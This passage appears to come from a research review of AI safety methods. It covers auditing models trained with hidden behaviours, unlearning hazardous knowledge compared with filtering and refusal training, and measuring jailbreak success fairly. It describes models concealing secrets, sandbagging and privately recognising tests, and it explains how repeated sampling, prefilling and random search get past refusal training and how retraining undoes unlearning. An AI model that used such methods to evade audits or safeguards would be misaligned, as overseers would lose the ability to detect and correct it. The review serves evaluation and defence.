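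A control showed that the white-box signal was real. Cywiński and colleagues applied the same tools to the original model, which had no secret. On ordinary prompts, the tools gave no benefit except a small one for the encoded instruction, which that model could partly decode. But the size of the signal depended on how the researchers had trained the models. In an earlier draft, the models with the secret word and the gender had seen no unrelated chat data in training, which made white-box tools unrealistically effective at finding the word. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated data.

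*AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), is a larger test. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if one of its ten final guesses was right.

| Tools in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
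| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, text completion or writing the user's turn | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model writing many inputs | 51.6–58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three tools with a helper model beat every white-box tool. The second and third rows show that their advantage came from the helper, since the same tools added nothing without it. The white-box tools that read activations had no helper. Sheshadri and colleagues filtered their output carefully but ran them on 50 fixed, generic prompts. Running them on the helper's inputs would be a fairer comparison. The result shows which tools work best today, but it is weaker evidence about the value of internal access itself.

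White-box tools did help in some cases. With chat alone, the agent found one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. SAE features raised this to 8 and activation oracles to 14, but prefilling with a helper raised it to 15. On the related task of describing how two models differ in behaviour, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that an improved language-model baseline performed about as well as an SAE-based method.

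Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the audit most favourable to white-box tools. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Agents with an NLA sometimes discovered this motive without access to the training data, and did so more often than agents without one. However, the researchers had extended an earlier grading rule to credit evidence from the model's internals, because the old rule undervalued it, and this change could also favour the NLA. When agents could search only the first-stage training data, where the flaws appeared in planted documents, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

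White-box results also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that the quirks were about equally strong. White-box results still varied widely. Mixing the quirks into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises, often made them harder to find than adding them afterwards. A high score on one set of planted behaviours may therefore reflect the training method more than the tool.

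### When a model's words cannot be trusted

People often argue that internal access will matter most when models lie. A deceptive model can give false answers, but it presumably still has to represent whatever it is acting on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an NLA's training rewards complete descriptions, so the NLA might report honestly even if the target model would not. The argument works only if black-box methods fail on deceptive models and white-box methods keep working.

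So far, black-box methods have failed less often than one might expect, because the best ones don't rely on honest answers. The models in Cywiński and colleagues' study denied their secrets, but prefilling still extracted two of the three. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

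White-box methods have also worked poorly on secretive models. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at that moment. *AuditBench* included some models with stronger training against confessing. If white-box tools help most when a model won't confess, they should have been most useful on these models. Instead, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points compared with chat alone, whereas they raised it by 0.9 to 6.7 points on models with weaker training. Black-box tools also did worse on the models with stronger training. On the hardest group of models, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

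The best evidence for the argument concerns models that suspect a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. On ten of them, the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. The rate on ordinary coding sessions was 4%. Making the evaluation prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, but a person reading the prompts could have predicted that. The researchers also steered the model towards or away from believing it was being tested, which was a stronger test because the prompts stayed the same. The NLA measure moved in the expected direction, even on exam questions where the model said nothing about a test.

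Asking a model a follow-up question might work in place of reading its internals, though a dishonest model could lie in its answer. Without a comparison of the two methods, we don't know how much access to the internals helps.

Karvonen and colleagues regard their negative result as a bad sign for these harder cases, where nobody can check a tool's output by editing the prompt. That view may be too pessimistic about hidden motives. They note that planted secrets often show up in activations as content missing from the prompt, whereas the natural behaviours they studied had causes in the prompt. A motive that a model brings to every conversation would also be missing from the prompt, so in that respect it would be more like a planted secret.

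## Unlearning compared with guardrails, refusal training and data filtering

Developers often want a model from which nobody can get certain information, such as expert knowledge about dangerous viruses or personal details that someone has demanded be deleted. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, particular knowledge.

The fair baseline for unlearning depends on whether the developer needs to keep information from users or remove it from the model. If users simply must not see the information, any method that withholds it will do, so unlearning should be compared with guardrails (prompts or filters around an unchanged model) and ordinary refusal training. If the model must not contain the information, a refusal is weak evidence of success, and the right reference is a model whose training data never included the relevant text. Developers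 who publish a model's weights also need the knowledge to be slow to relearn, because anyone can then train the model further. A fair test of this gives the same further training to every model, including one originally trained without the text.

### How unlearning methods work

Most methods fine-tune a model on a forget set $D_f$, which contains the unwanted material, and a retain set $D_r$, which stands for everything else. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set:

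$$L_{\text{GD}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\ell(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\ell(y \mid x)\right], \qquad \ell(y \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to answer $y$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the forget and retain terms. Without the retain term, the method is gradient ascent. The loss on the forget set can grow without limit, so training keeps increasing it and can ruin the whole model.

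Negative preference optimisation (NPO) was a response to this problem. As written in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), which pairs NPO with refusal training, the loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta} \, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\beta \log r\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_0$ is the original model's probability and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Differentiating shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but multiplies each push by

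$$w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, this weight starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 once the answer is 100 times less likely than before, and to 0.02 once it is 10,000 times less likely. NPO therefore puts less weight on answers the model has already stopped giving.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, released it together with a test of hazardous knowledge. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) contains 4,157 expert-written multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions stay close to dangerous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive parts. Each has four options, so guessing gives 25%. RMU minimises

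$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \right\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \right\rVert_2^2$$

Here $h_\theta$ and $h_0$ are the activations of the new and original models at one layer, $u$ is a random direction, and $c$ is its strength. On hazardous text, the later layers receive something close to a meaningless vector, while the activations on other text should stay as they were.

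One version of the WMDP paper used a meaningful direction instead of the random one, taking the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" some topic and "You are an expert at" the same topic. Li and colleagues considered this more precise than a generic direction. It reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions to 29.3% and kept 57.0% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The published figures for RMU are 31.2% and 57.1%, so the meaning of the direction seems to have contributed very little.

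### Prompts and filters

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) examined how well developers could achieve unlearning without changing a model's weights. They assumed that users access the model only through the developer's interface and do not try to bypass the safeguards.

TOFU, a standard forgetting test, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Thaker and colleagues left the trained model unchanged and blocked a response whenever a forgotten author's name appeared. This keyword filter withheld 100%, 94% and 92% of the answers it should have withheld in the three versions, and it let through all the others. It worked well because nearly every question in TOFU is about exactly one author and names that author. A real user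 could ask about a person without naming them. The filter also leaves the information about the authors in the model's weights, and it would fail a stricter part of TOFU that compares the model with one retrained without the forgotten authors.

A one-line prompt had no effect on TOFU. On a test about the Harry Potter books, an instruction to answer as if the model had never known them halved a familiarity score for Llama-2-7B, though 20 steps of fine-tuning did better. The same prompt worked better on larger models. But it also cut Llama-2-7B's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from 57.7% to 18.9%, below the 25% that guessing would give. Fine-tuning lowered that score by only two points. On three other general tests, the prompt's effect ranged from a small gain to a loss of about ten points. Thaker and colleagues suggest that the models are very sensitive to how a question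 is phrased. An irrelevant instruction probably affects newer models less, and a developer could add the prompt only to questions about Harry Potter.

The WMDP experiment used Llama-2-7B to judge whether each question would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science. If not, the main model was told to give a wrong answer. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the last two columns are MMLU subjects close to the hazardous ones.

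| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | All MMLU | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 45.0 |
| Prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 66.0 |
| Filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 56.6 | 48.2 | 64.0 |

RMU removed far more of the targeted knowledge than either guardrail, but it also reduced accuracy on introductory virology to the level of guessing, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The filter kept almost all of the neighbouring knowledge, partly because its question about college exams closely matches how the benchmark separates what a model should keep from what it should lose. The 10-point lead over RMU that Thaker and colleagues report for the filter on WMDP's chemistry questions is meaningless, because Li and colleagues never applied RMU to chemistry, and its score there is exactly the unmodified model's.

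The biology scores are also hard to interpret because, as *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found, always picking the longest answer gets 46% on these questions. A model could therefore score about as well as the prompted and filtered ones without knowing any biology. And a method that brings a model down to 31% may have disrupted both its knowledge and how it answers multiple-choice questions.

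### Comparing forgetting at equal retention

The table leaves open whether RMU or the filter is better, since one forgets more and the other retains more. The same difficulty arises between unlearning methods, and authors can exploit it by emphasising whichever side favours their own. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, dealt with it by mixing the weights from before and after unlearning:

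$$\theta_{\text{mix}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

For each method, they chose the largest $\alpha$ at which the mixed model still kept a fixed share of its original score on the retained data. With retention about equal, they could compare methods on forgetting alone.

Wang and colleagues measured both with extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest word for word. If it must be given the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.75. They preferred this measure because its ranking of models changed least after attempts to restore the forgotten knowledge. They tuned every method. The table shows extraction strength on the forgotten TOFU answers for Llama-2-7B, where lower is better. The KL method is gradient ascent with a term that keeps the model's predictions on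 retained data close to the original ones.

| Method | 1% forgotten | 5% forgotten | 10% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Gradient difference | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| KL | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| RMU | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The KL method beat NPO in all three columns, and gradient difference beat NPO in two. According to Wang and colleagues, the older methods mainly needed a well-chosen weight on the retain term. Earlier papers had often dismissed variants of gradient ascent as too destructive. Plain gradient ascent, which has no retain term, did destroy the model before mixing, scoring near 0 on both forgotten and retained answers.

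The ranking depends on the model. On the smaller Phi-1.5, NPO made the model forget the original answers better than gradient difference did in all three settings, but it did worse on paraphrased versions in two of them. Retention was only roughly equal, as the methods differed by up to 0.03 in each column of the table. Li and colleagues designed RMU to remove a whole subject using related documents, while TOFU tests whether a model can forget particular sentences it has memorised, so RMU's poor results don't show that it fails at its intended task.

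### Refusal training

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, so an unlearning method should be compared with that training on the same data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison on two chat models in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*. They gave every safety method the same 100 harmful questions and 1,000 ordinary conversations. For the harmful questions, plain refusal training used only written refusals, while the other methods could also use a harmful answer to each question.

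One of these was direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train models on pairs of better and worse answers. Its loss for one question is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log r_s - \beta \log r_h\right)$$

where $r_s$ and $r_h$ show how much more likely the safe and the harmful answer have become since training began. Without the safe answer, what remains is NPO's loss up to a constant factor. So NPO is the negative half of a standard preference method, and one might expect DPO to behave like unlearning too.

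The table shows, in percentages, the attack success rate of ten hand-written jailbreaks on harmful questions that were not in the training data, and how often each model refused harmless questions that look harmful. Circuit breaking is a method related to RMU that trains the model to make its activations on harmful text perpendicular to what they were before training.

| Method | Mistral, attacks | Mistral, false refusals | Llama, attacks | Llama, false refusals |
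|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 74.2 | 2.8 | 67.8 | 4.0 |
| Refusal training | 27.3 | 5.6 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 7.7 | 17.6 | 24.1 | 8.8 |
| DPO, small $\beta$ | 0.4 | 24.4 | 0.2 | 35.6 |
| RMU | 14.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 7.4 | 10.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| NPO-type loss with refusal training | 1.7 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 29.6 |

DPO with a small $\beta$ stopped as many of these attacks as any unlearning method, although unlearning would look like a large advance if refusal training were the only baseline. DPO with this setting also made typical harmful answers extremely improbable, and Zhang and colleagues accept that it counts as an unlearning method. Most of the gain over refusal training therefore seems to come from training against examples of harmful answers, which plain refusal training does not use. The advantage of the better unlearning methods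 over DPO, at least in this test, is fewer false refusals. Circuit breaking on Llama refused 5.2% of the harmless questions, compared with 35.6% for DPO with a small $\beta$. Zhang and colleagues note that adding such questions to the training data can greatly reduce false refusals, but DPO's training data here did not include them.

The study's main finding is that unlearning the answers to 100 questions also protected against questions on other subjects. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to similarities between harmful answers, which share phrases and steps and lie close together in the model's activations. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes real forgetting less likely, because a person who forgot how to pick locks would not also forget chemistry. Learning to avoid a certain kind of answer would produce this pattern.

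*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared RMU, NPO and DPO on WMDP's biology questions. All three lowered accuracy from 64% to between 28% and 30%, so they were about equally effective by that measure. A little retraining recovered much of the lost accuracy in each case, so none of the methods had removed the knowledge in a lasting way.

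### Leaving the material out of training

If a model never learns something, there is no knowledge to recover. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

Their filter has two stages. A language model generated a list of key terms from documents on WMDP's biology topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in the training data without further checks. A small classifier then checked the remaining 8% and removed those it judged hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so for the first 500 billion tokens of their main filtered models, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms. For the last 50 billion tokens, they did the same for one model but used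 the classifier for another, keeping about half of the flagged documents. They repeated some text for the filtered models so that all models trained on the same number of tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking as the post-training baseline, which had resisted retraining best in an earlier benchmark. They applied it to the unfiltered model, both alone and combined with adversarial training on the model's activations. They also modified the test to make it harder to guess from the answer options. One version kept only the 868 biology questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone, and another had the model rate each answer without seeing the others.

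Before any retraining, filtering had no clear advantage over circuit breaking. Circuit breaking scored slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering scored slightly better when the model rated each answer separately. Neither did much damage to general abilities. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text on biological threats, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as the models with post-training safeguards. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

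These tests used one learning rate. A badly tuned retraining run makes a safeguard look strong, just as a badly tuned baseline makes a new method look good. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained models from many unlearning methods, and one of the filtered models, under several settings. Every model reached the target score under at least one setting. The filtered model took longer than the others but far fewer than 10,000 steps. It can't be compared directly with the other models, because it had a different starting model, or with the original tests, because they were scored differently. Filtering still performed best in both studies, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on how the retraining is done.

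Circuit breaking partly makes up for a weakness in data filtering. The filtered models answered hazardous questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, as it might in a system that searches the web. Models with circuit breaking answered them poorly even with the passage. Combining the two methods gave the best results overall, though the combination did not hold up in every test.

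### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering out whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and misses the occasional hazardous sentence in an otherwise harmless document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in while preserving knowledge of biology. One version of the method leaves the medical tokens in the input but does not train the model to predict them. The stricter version also replaces each one with a placeholder.

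To label the tokens, Rathi and Radford combined a sparse autoencoder with a linear probe, which are usually competing methods. They used about 600 medical features from the autoencoder to label a sample of text, then trained the probe on those labels, using activations from a small language model, and ran it on the full training data. Running the autoencoder on all the data would have taken too much compute, and they cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues, among others, that linear probes are better classifiers.

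In the cleanest comparison, Rathi and Radford used models with 521 million parameters and removed between 3% and 50% of tokens with either a token filter or a document filter. At any level of medical ability, the models with token filtering were better at biology. The comparison is fair because both filters were probes on the same small language model, and the document filter had its own labels and was, if anything, the more accurate classifier.

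Rathi and Radford also estimated the effect in compute for their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. To predict medical text equally well, an unfiltered model would need about 7,000 times less compute than a model trained with the stricter token filter, and about 30 times less than one trained with document filtering. These figures need some care because they set each filter to its own best threshold and did not match the two on what they retained. The estimates also rest on prediction loss, which is what filtering acts on. On two medical exams, both kinds of filtering brought the models close to guessing, so the exams could hardly show a difference of this size.

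Rathi and Radford then measured how much medical text each model needed to reach the unfiltered model's level, tuning the learning rate for each. It took 1.5 times as many tokens with document filtering as with RMU, 3 times as many with the looser token filter, and 13 times as many with the stricter one.

After the same refusal training, models with the stricter token filter refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Ignorance of medicine therefore didn't keep the token-filtered models from learning to refuse questions about it, although earlier work had found a problem of this kind with toxic language. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models only have to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This would not help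 with toxic language, which consists of words that a model has seen in other contexts.

### Filtering as the baseline to beat

By late 2026, filtering had become the baseline that new methods had to beat. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of all tokens, from the training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents, to make it worse at predicting them. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

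| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as document filtering. It barely reduced general ability, and it reduced biology ability less than token filtering or RMU did. The comparison is careful in several respects. Glarou and Jaggi gave RMU as many medical tokens as DETER used, tuned the retraining learning rate separately for each model, and set the token filter's strength to match DETER's general performance. They did not adjust for DETER's extra computation, but one additional step in 50 should add only about 2%.

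Rathi and Radford found that RMU was easier to undo than document filtering, but in this table it is harder. This is probably because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that was already filtered. RMU on a filtered model is the stronger baseline, and token filtering's advantage over it at the largest size is only about 1.5 times.

In ablations of DETER on small models, suppression made retraining harder even without filtering, but combining the two gave a much better balance with general ability. Plain gradient ascent did better than six more elaborate objectives, despite its bad reputation when applied after training. DETER also keeps separate optimiser statistics, which are running records of past updates, for ordinary training and for suppression. When Glarou and Jaggi let the two share statistics in their smallest model, the loss on medical text rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, but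 nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of retraining. The shared version was no harder to retrain overall and did much worse on biology, so choosing by the loss before retraining alone would have favoured the wrong version.

Every method in the table was eventually undone, and undoing even DETER took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had withstood 300 million tokens, or about 0.055% of their training data. Much of this difference probably comes from how recovery was measured, since a model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary long before it can answer questions about medicine. In Glarou and Jaggi's longer retraining runs, DETER kept its lead over document filtering on medical questions, but token filtering had caught up with DETER by the end.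 They suggest combining the two.

### Costs, and when filtering is unavailable

Guardrails take the fewest resources to set up. A keyword list requires almost none, and Thaker and colleagues trained a classifier for TOFU on a single graphics card. But a filter that uses a language model adds some computation to every request and may get worse as the list of forbidden topics grows. Unlearning and refusal training require one short round of fine-tuning per model, plus the work of collecting examples.

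Filtering the training data adds little computation only for someone who is about to train a model anyway. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their classifier used 0.83% of the computation for training, and the complete filtering run took a day and a half on 80 GPUs. But anyone who starts from a finished model would have to retrain it from scratch, and Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that most users have no say in what goes into the training data. Filtering also comes too late when someone asks for deletion after training, or when nobody had thought of a danger at the time the developer chose the data. In those cases, the fair comparison is between unlearning, refusal training and guardrails.

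Guardrails are not a relevant comparison when a model's weights are published, because whoever runs the model can leave them off. Unlearning then has to be judged by how long it survives retraining, and data filtering is the baseline if the developer also trained the model. Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information it is given, but this can be useful in a closed model, where the developer controls every request. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for approved researchers only, so that those researchers and the public could use the same model.

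## Jailbreak attacks and defences compared at equal budgets

Developers use jailbreaks to test refusal training, guardrails and unlearning, and papers usually report the results as an attack success rate. Most papers count an attack on a request as successful if any try works, so the rate depends on the number of tries as well as on the attack.

### How extra tries raise the success rate

If each try on a request succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

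$$P_k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a plain request has a 2% chance of working on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once is 2% for one try, 18% for ten and 87% for 100. Sending it 100 times would therefore do better than a new attack that succeeds on 80% of requests within 100 tries, although the attack looks far better when its 80% is compared with the plain request's 2% for a single try.

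*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison that gave two jailbreak methods different numbers of tries. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for an optimiser that uses the model's gradients. Their method varied the sampling settings and kept the best of 392 answers to each request, while the optimiser got one answer per request, after 500 steps. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates do not show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the optimiser's intermediate prompts instead.

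Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much repetition alone raises the success rate. In a benchmark of 17 jailbreaks, unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B had a success rate of 0.31 with one try each, while the best jailbreak had a rate of 0.88 with about 50 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each unmodified request at a high temperature, the rate was 0.83. Their judge was not identical to the benchmark's, and many of the requests were not clearly harmful. Of ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

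Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested 50 requests from another dataset at an ordinary temperature. Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers when they sent each request once. Within 100 tries, it gave a harmful answer to 50% of the requests according to their strictest judge, and to about 42% according to an informal manual check. The best of eight jailbreaks reached only 30% on this model with the same judge, but with one answer per request. If every request had the same probability $p$ of getting a harmful answer on each try, a $p$ of 0.7% would be enough to reach 50% within 100 tries. A test with one try on each of 50 requests would then show no successes about 70% of the time.

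### When some requests are harder than others

The formula applies to a single request. Across a set of requests, the average one-try rate does not determine the rate after many tries:

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 4% for half of them, 0 for the rest | 2% | 17% | 49% |
| 20% for a tenth of them, 0 for the rest | 2% | 9% | 10% |

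Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed the sampling temperature. The success rate for one try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate over 49 tries rose. At higher temperatures, fewer requests had almost no chance of success, as in the higher rows of the table.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual requests follow the formula, while the average rises much more slowly because a few requests have a tiny $p$. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this to predict the success rate $A_N$ after $N$ tries from the rate $A_n$ after a smaller number $n$:

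$$A_N \approx 1 - (1 - A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The estimate of $\alpha$ comes from how $p$ varies between requests, and it is smaller when more requests have a very low $p$. If an attack succeeds on 60% of requests within 100 tries and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the predicted rate for 1,000 tries is 80%. Assuming the same $p$ for every request would give more than 99.9%. Predictions from 100 tries to 1,000 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive method. The formula assumes that $p$ follows a Beta distribution. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) models the differences between requests with a log-normal distribution and disputes that success follows a clean power law, so predictions for much larger numbers of tries are less certain.

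### Simple attacks with the same number of tries

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 attacks on five models, with at most 100 calls to the target model per request. The table shows success rates in percent for some of the attacks. ReNeLLM, TAP, PAIR and AutoDAN use a second language model to help write or revise the prompts.

| Attack | Calls allowed | Average of five models | GPT-4o |
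|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 100 | 98.7 | 98.5 |
| CodeAttack (fixed templates) | 8 | 90.7 | 89.0 |
| Random changes to the text | 100 | 81.3 | 54.5 |
| TAP | 100 | 70.3 | 85.0 |
| PAIR | 100 | 60.8 | 78.5 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 27.7 | 29.5 |

On average, random changes beat six of the seven attacks that use a second model. The exception, ReNeLLM, needed only about four calls per request, so its advantage is not due to extra tries. On GPT-4o, however, TAP and PAIR were well ahead of random changes. The ranking can also depend on the budget. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led random changes 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but random changes led 96.0% to 91.5% after 100.

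Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can use different amounts of compute. ReNeLLM, for example, makes few calls to the target but many to its own attacker model. Providers limit calls to the target and may suspend accounts that send harmful requests, so He and colleagues count those calls. For someone running a downloaded model, total compute is the more relevant limit. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one optimisation step can take up to about 100 times as much compute as sampling one more answer. An attack that runs 500 optimisation steps and then samples one answer could therefore have used the same compute to sample thousands of answers.

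Random search is another strong baseline. It makes random edits to a prompt and keeps those that bring the model closer to complying. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, counted the total compute of five attacks on ten models. Random search had an average success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.28 for the gradient-based optimiser and 0.10 to 0.22 for the other three. It still reached 0.82 after the researchers added a filter against unnatural text and adapted the attacks to it. But random search starts from a ready-made template, and Boreiko and colleagues warn that this hides some of the effort the attack requires. The same is true of CodeAttack's templates.

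Attack success rates depend so much on the test set-up that they are hardly comparable across papers. PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B in Boreiko and colleagues' test and on 79.5% in He and colleagues' test. The two studies used different attacker models and budgets, and Boreiko and colleagues gave the target a protective system prompt.

Prefilling, in which the user supplies the start of the model's answer, requires no search. Boreiko and colleagues exclude it because their test represents a chat service, where users can't write the model's part of the conversation. That is reasonable there, but an attack that needs gradients requires access to the weights, and anyone with the weights can also prefill answers. A paper on such an attack should therefore report what prefilling achieves with the same number of samples.

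### Judges that count useless answers

An answer can avoid refusing without being any help to a criminal. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that the automated judges of the time greatly overstated success compared with human graders. It also found that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make the model less capable. Its own judge gives refusals a score of 0. For other answers, it rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) they are, from 1 to 5, and computes

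$$z = \frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

An answer rated 3 and 4 scores 0.625, while a vague and unconvincing one rated 1 and 1 scores 0, like a refusal.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can change an attack's measured success rate. An attack that translates requests into less common languages had a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight attacks, when the judge only looked for refusal phrases. When the judge was a language model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions, the rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. For one target model, they read the 50 answers that a scoring model had picked as the most harmful, and 31 of them just translated the request back into English.

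Extra tries make a lenient judge worse. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of useless answers, an attack that produces nothing but useless answers appears to succeed on 1% of requests with one try and on 63% with 100. Judge errors can also distort comparisons between models. If $\alpha$ now stands for the true success rate, the expected measured rate for a single try is

$$\text{measured rate} = t\,\alpha + f\,(1 - \alpha)$$

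where $t$ is the share of harmful answers that the judge accepts and $f$ the share of harmless ones. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on two models and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false alarms on one model and misses more harmful answers on the other.

Judges can also undercount harmful answers. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share a judge missed by up to 0.24. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), combining several judges isn't enough to solve the problem, but better instructions help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that judging methods using the same language model differed greatly in how well they agreed with human labels, and that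 the more structured methods agreed most.

### Noise in small comparisons

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer et al., 2025) describes how small datasets and flawed judges add noise. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. If two attacks are tested on separate sets of this size, their success rates must differ by about 11 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 50 requests each, as in Nguyen and colleagues' study, they must differ by about 20 points. Testing both attacks on the same requests can reduce the noise if the analysis compares them request by request.

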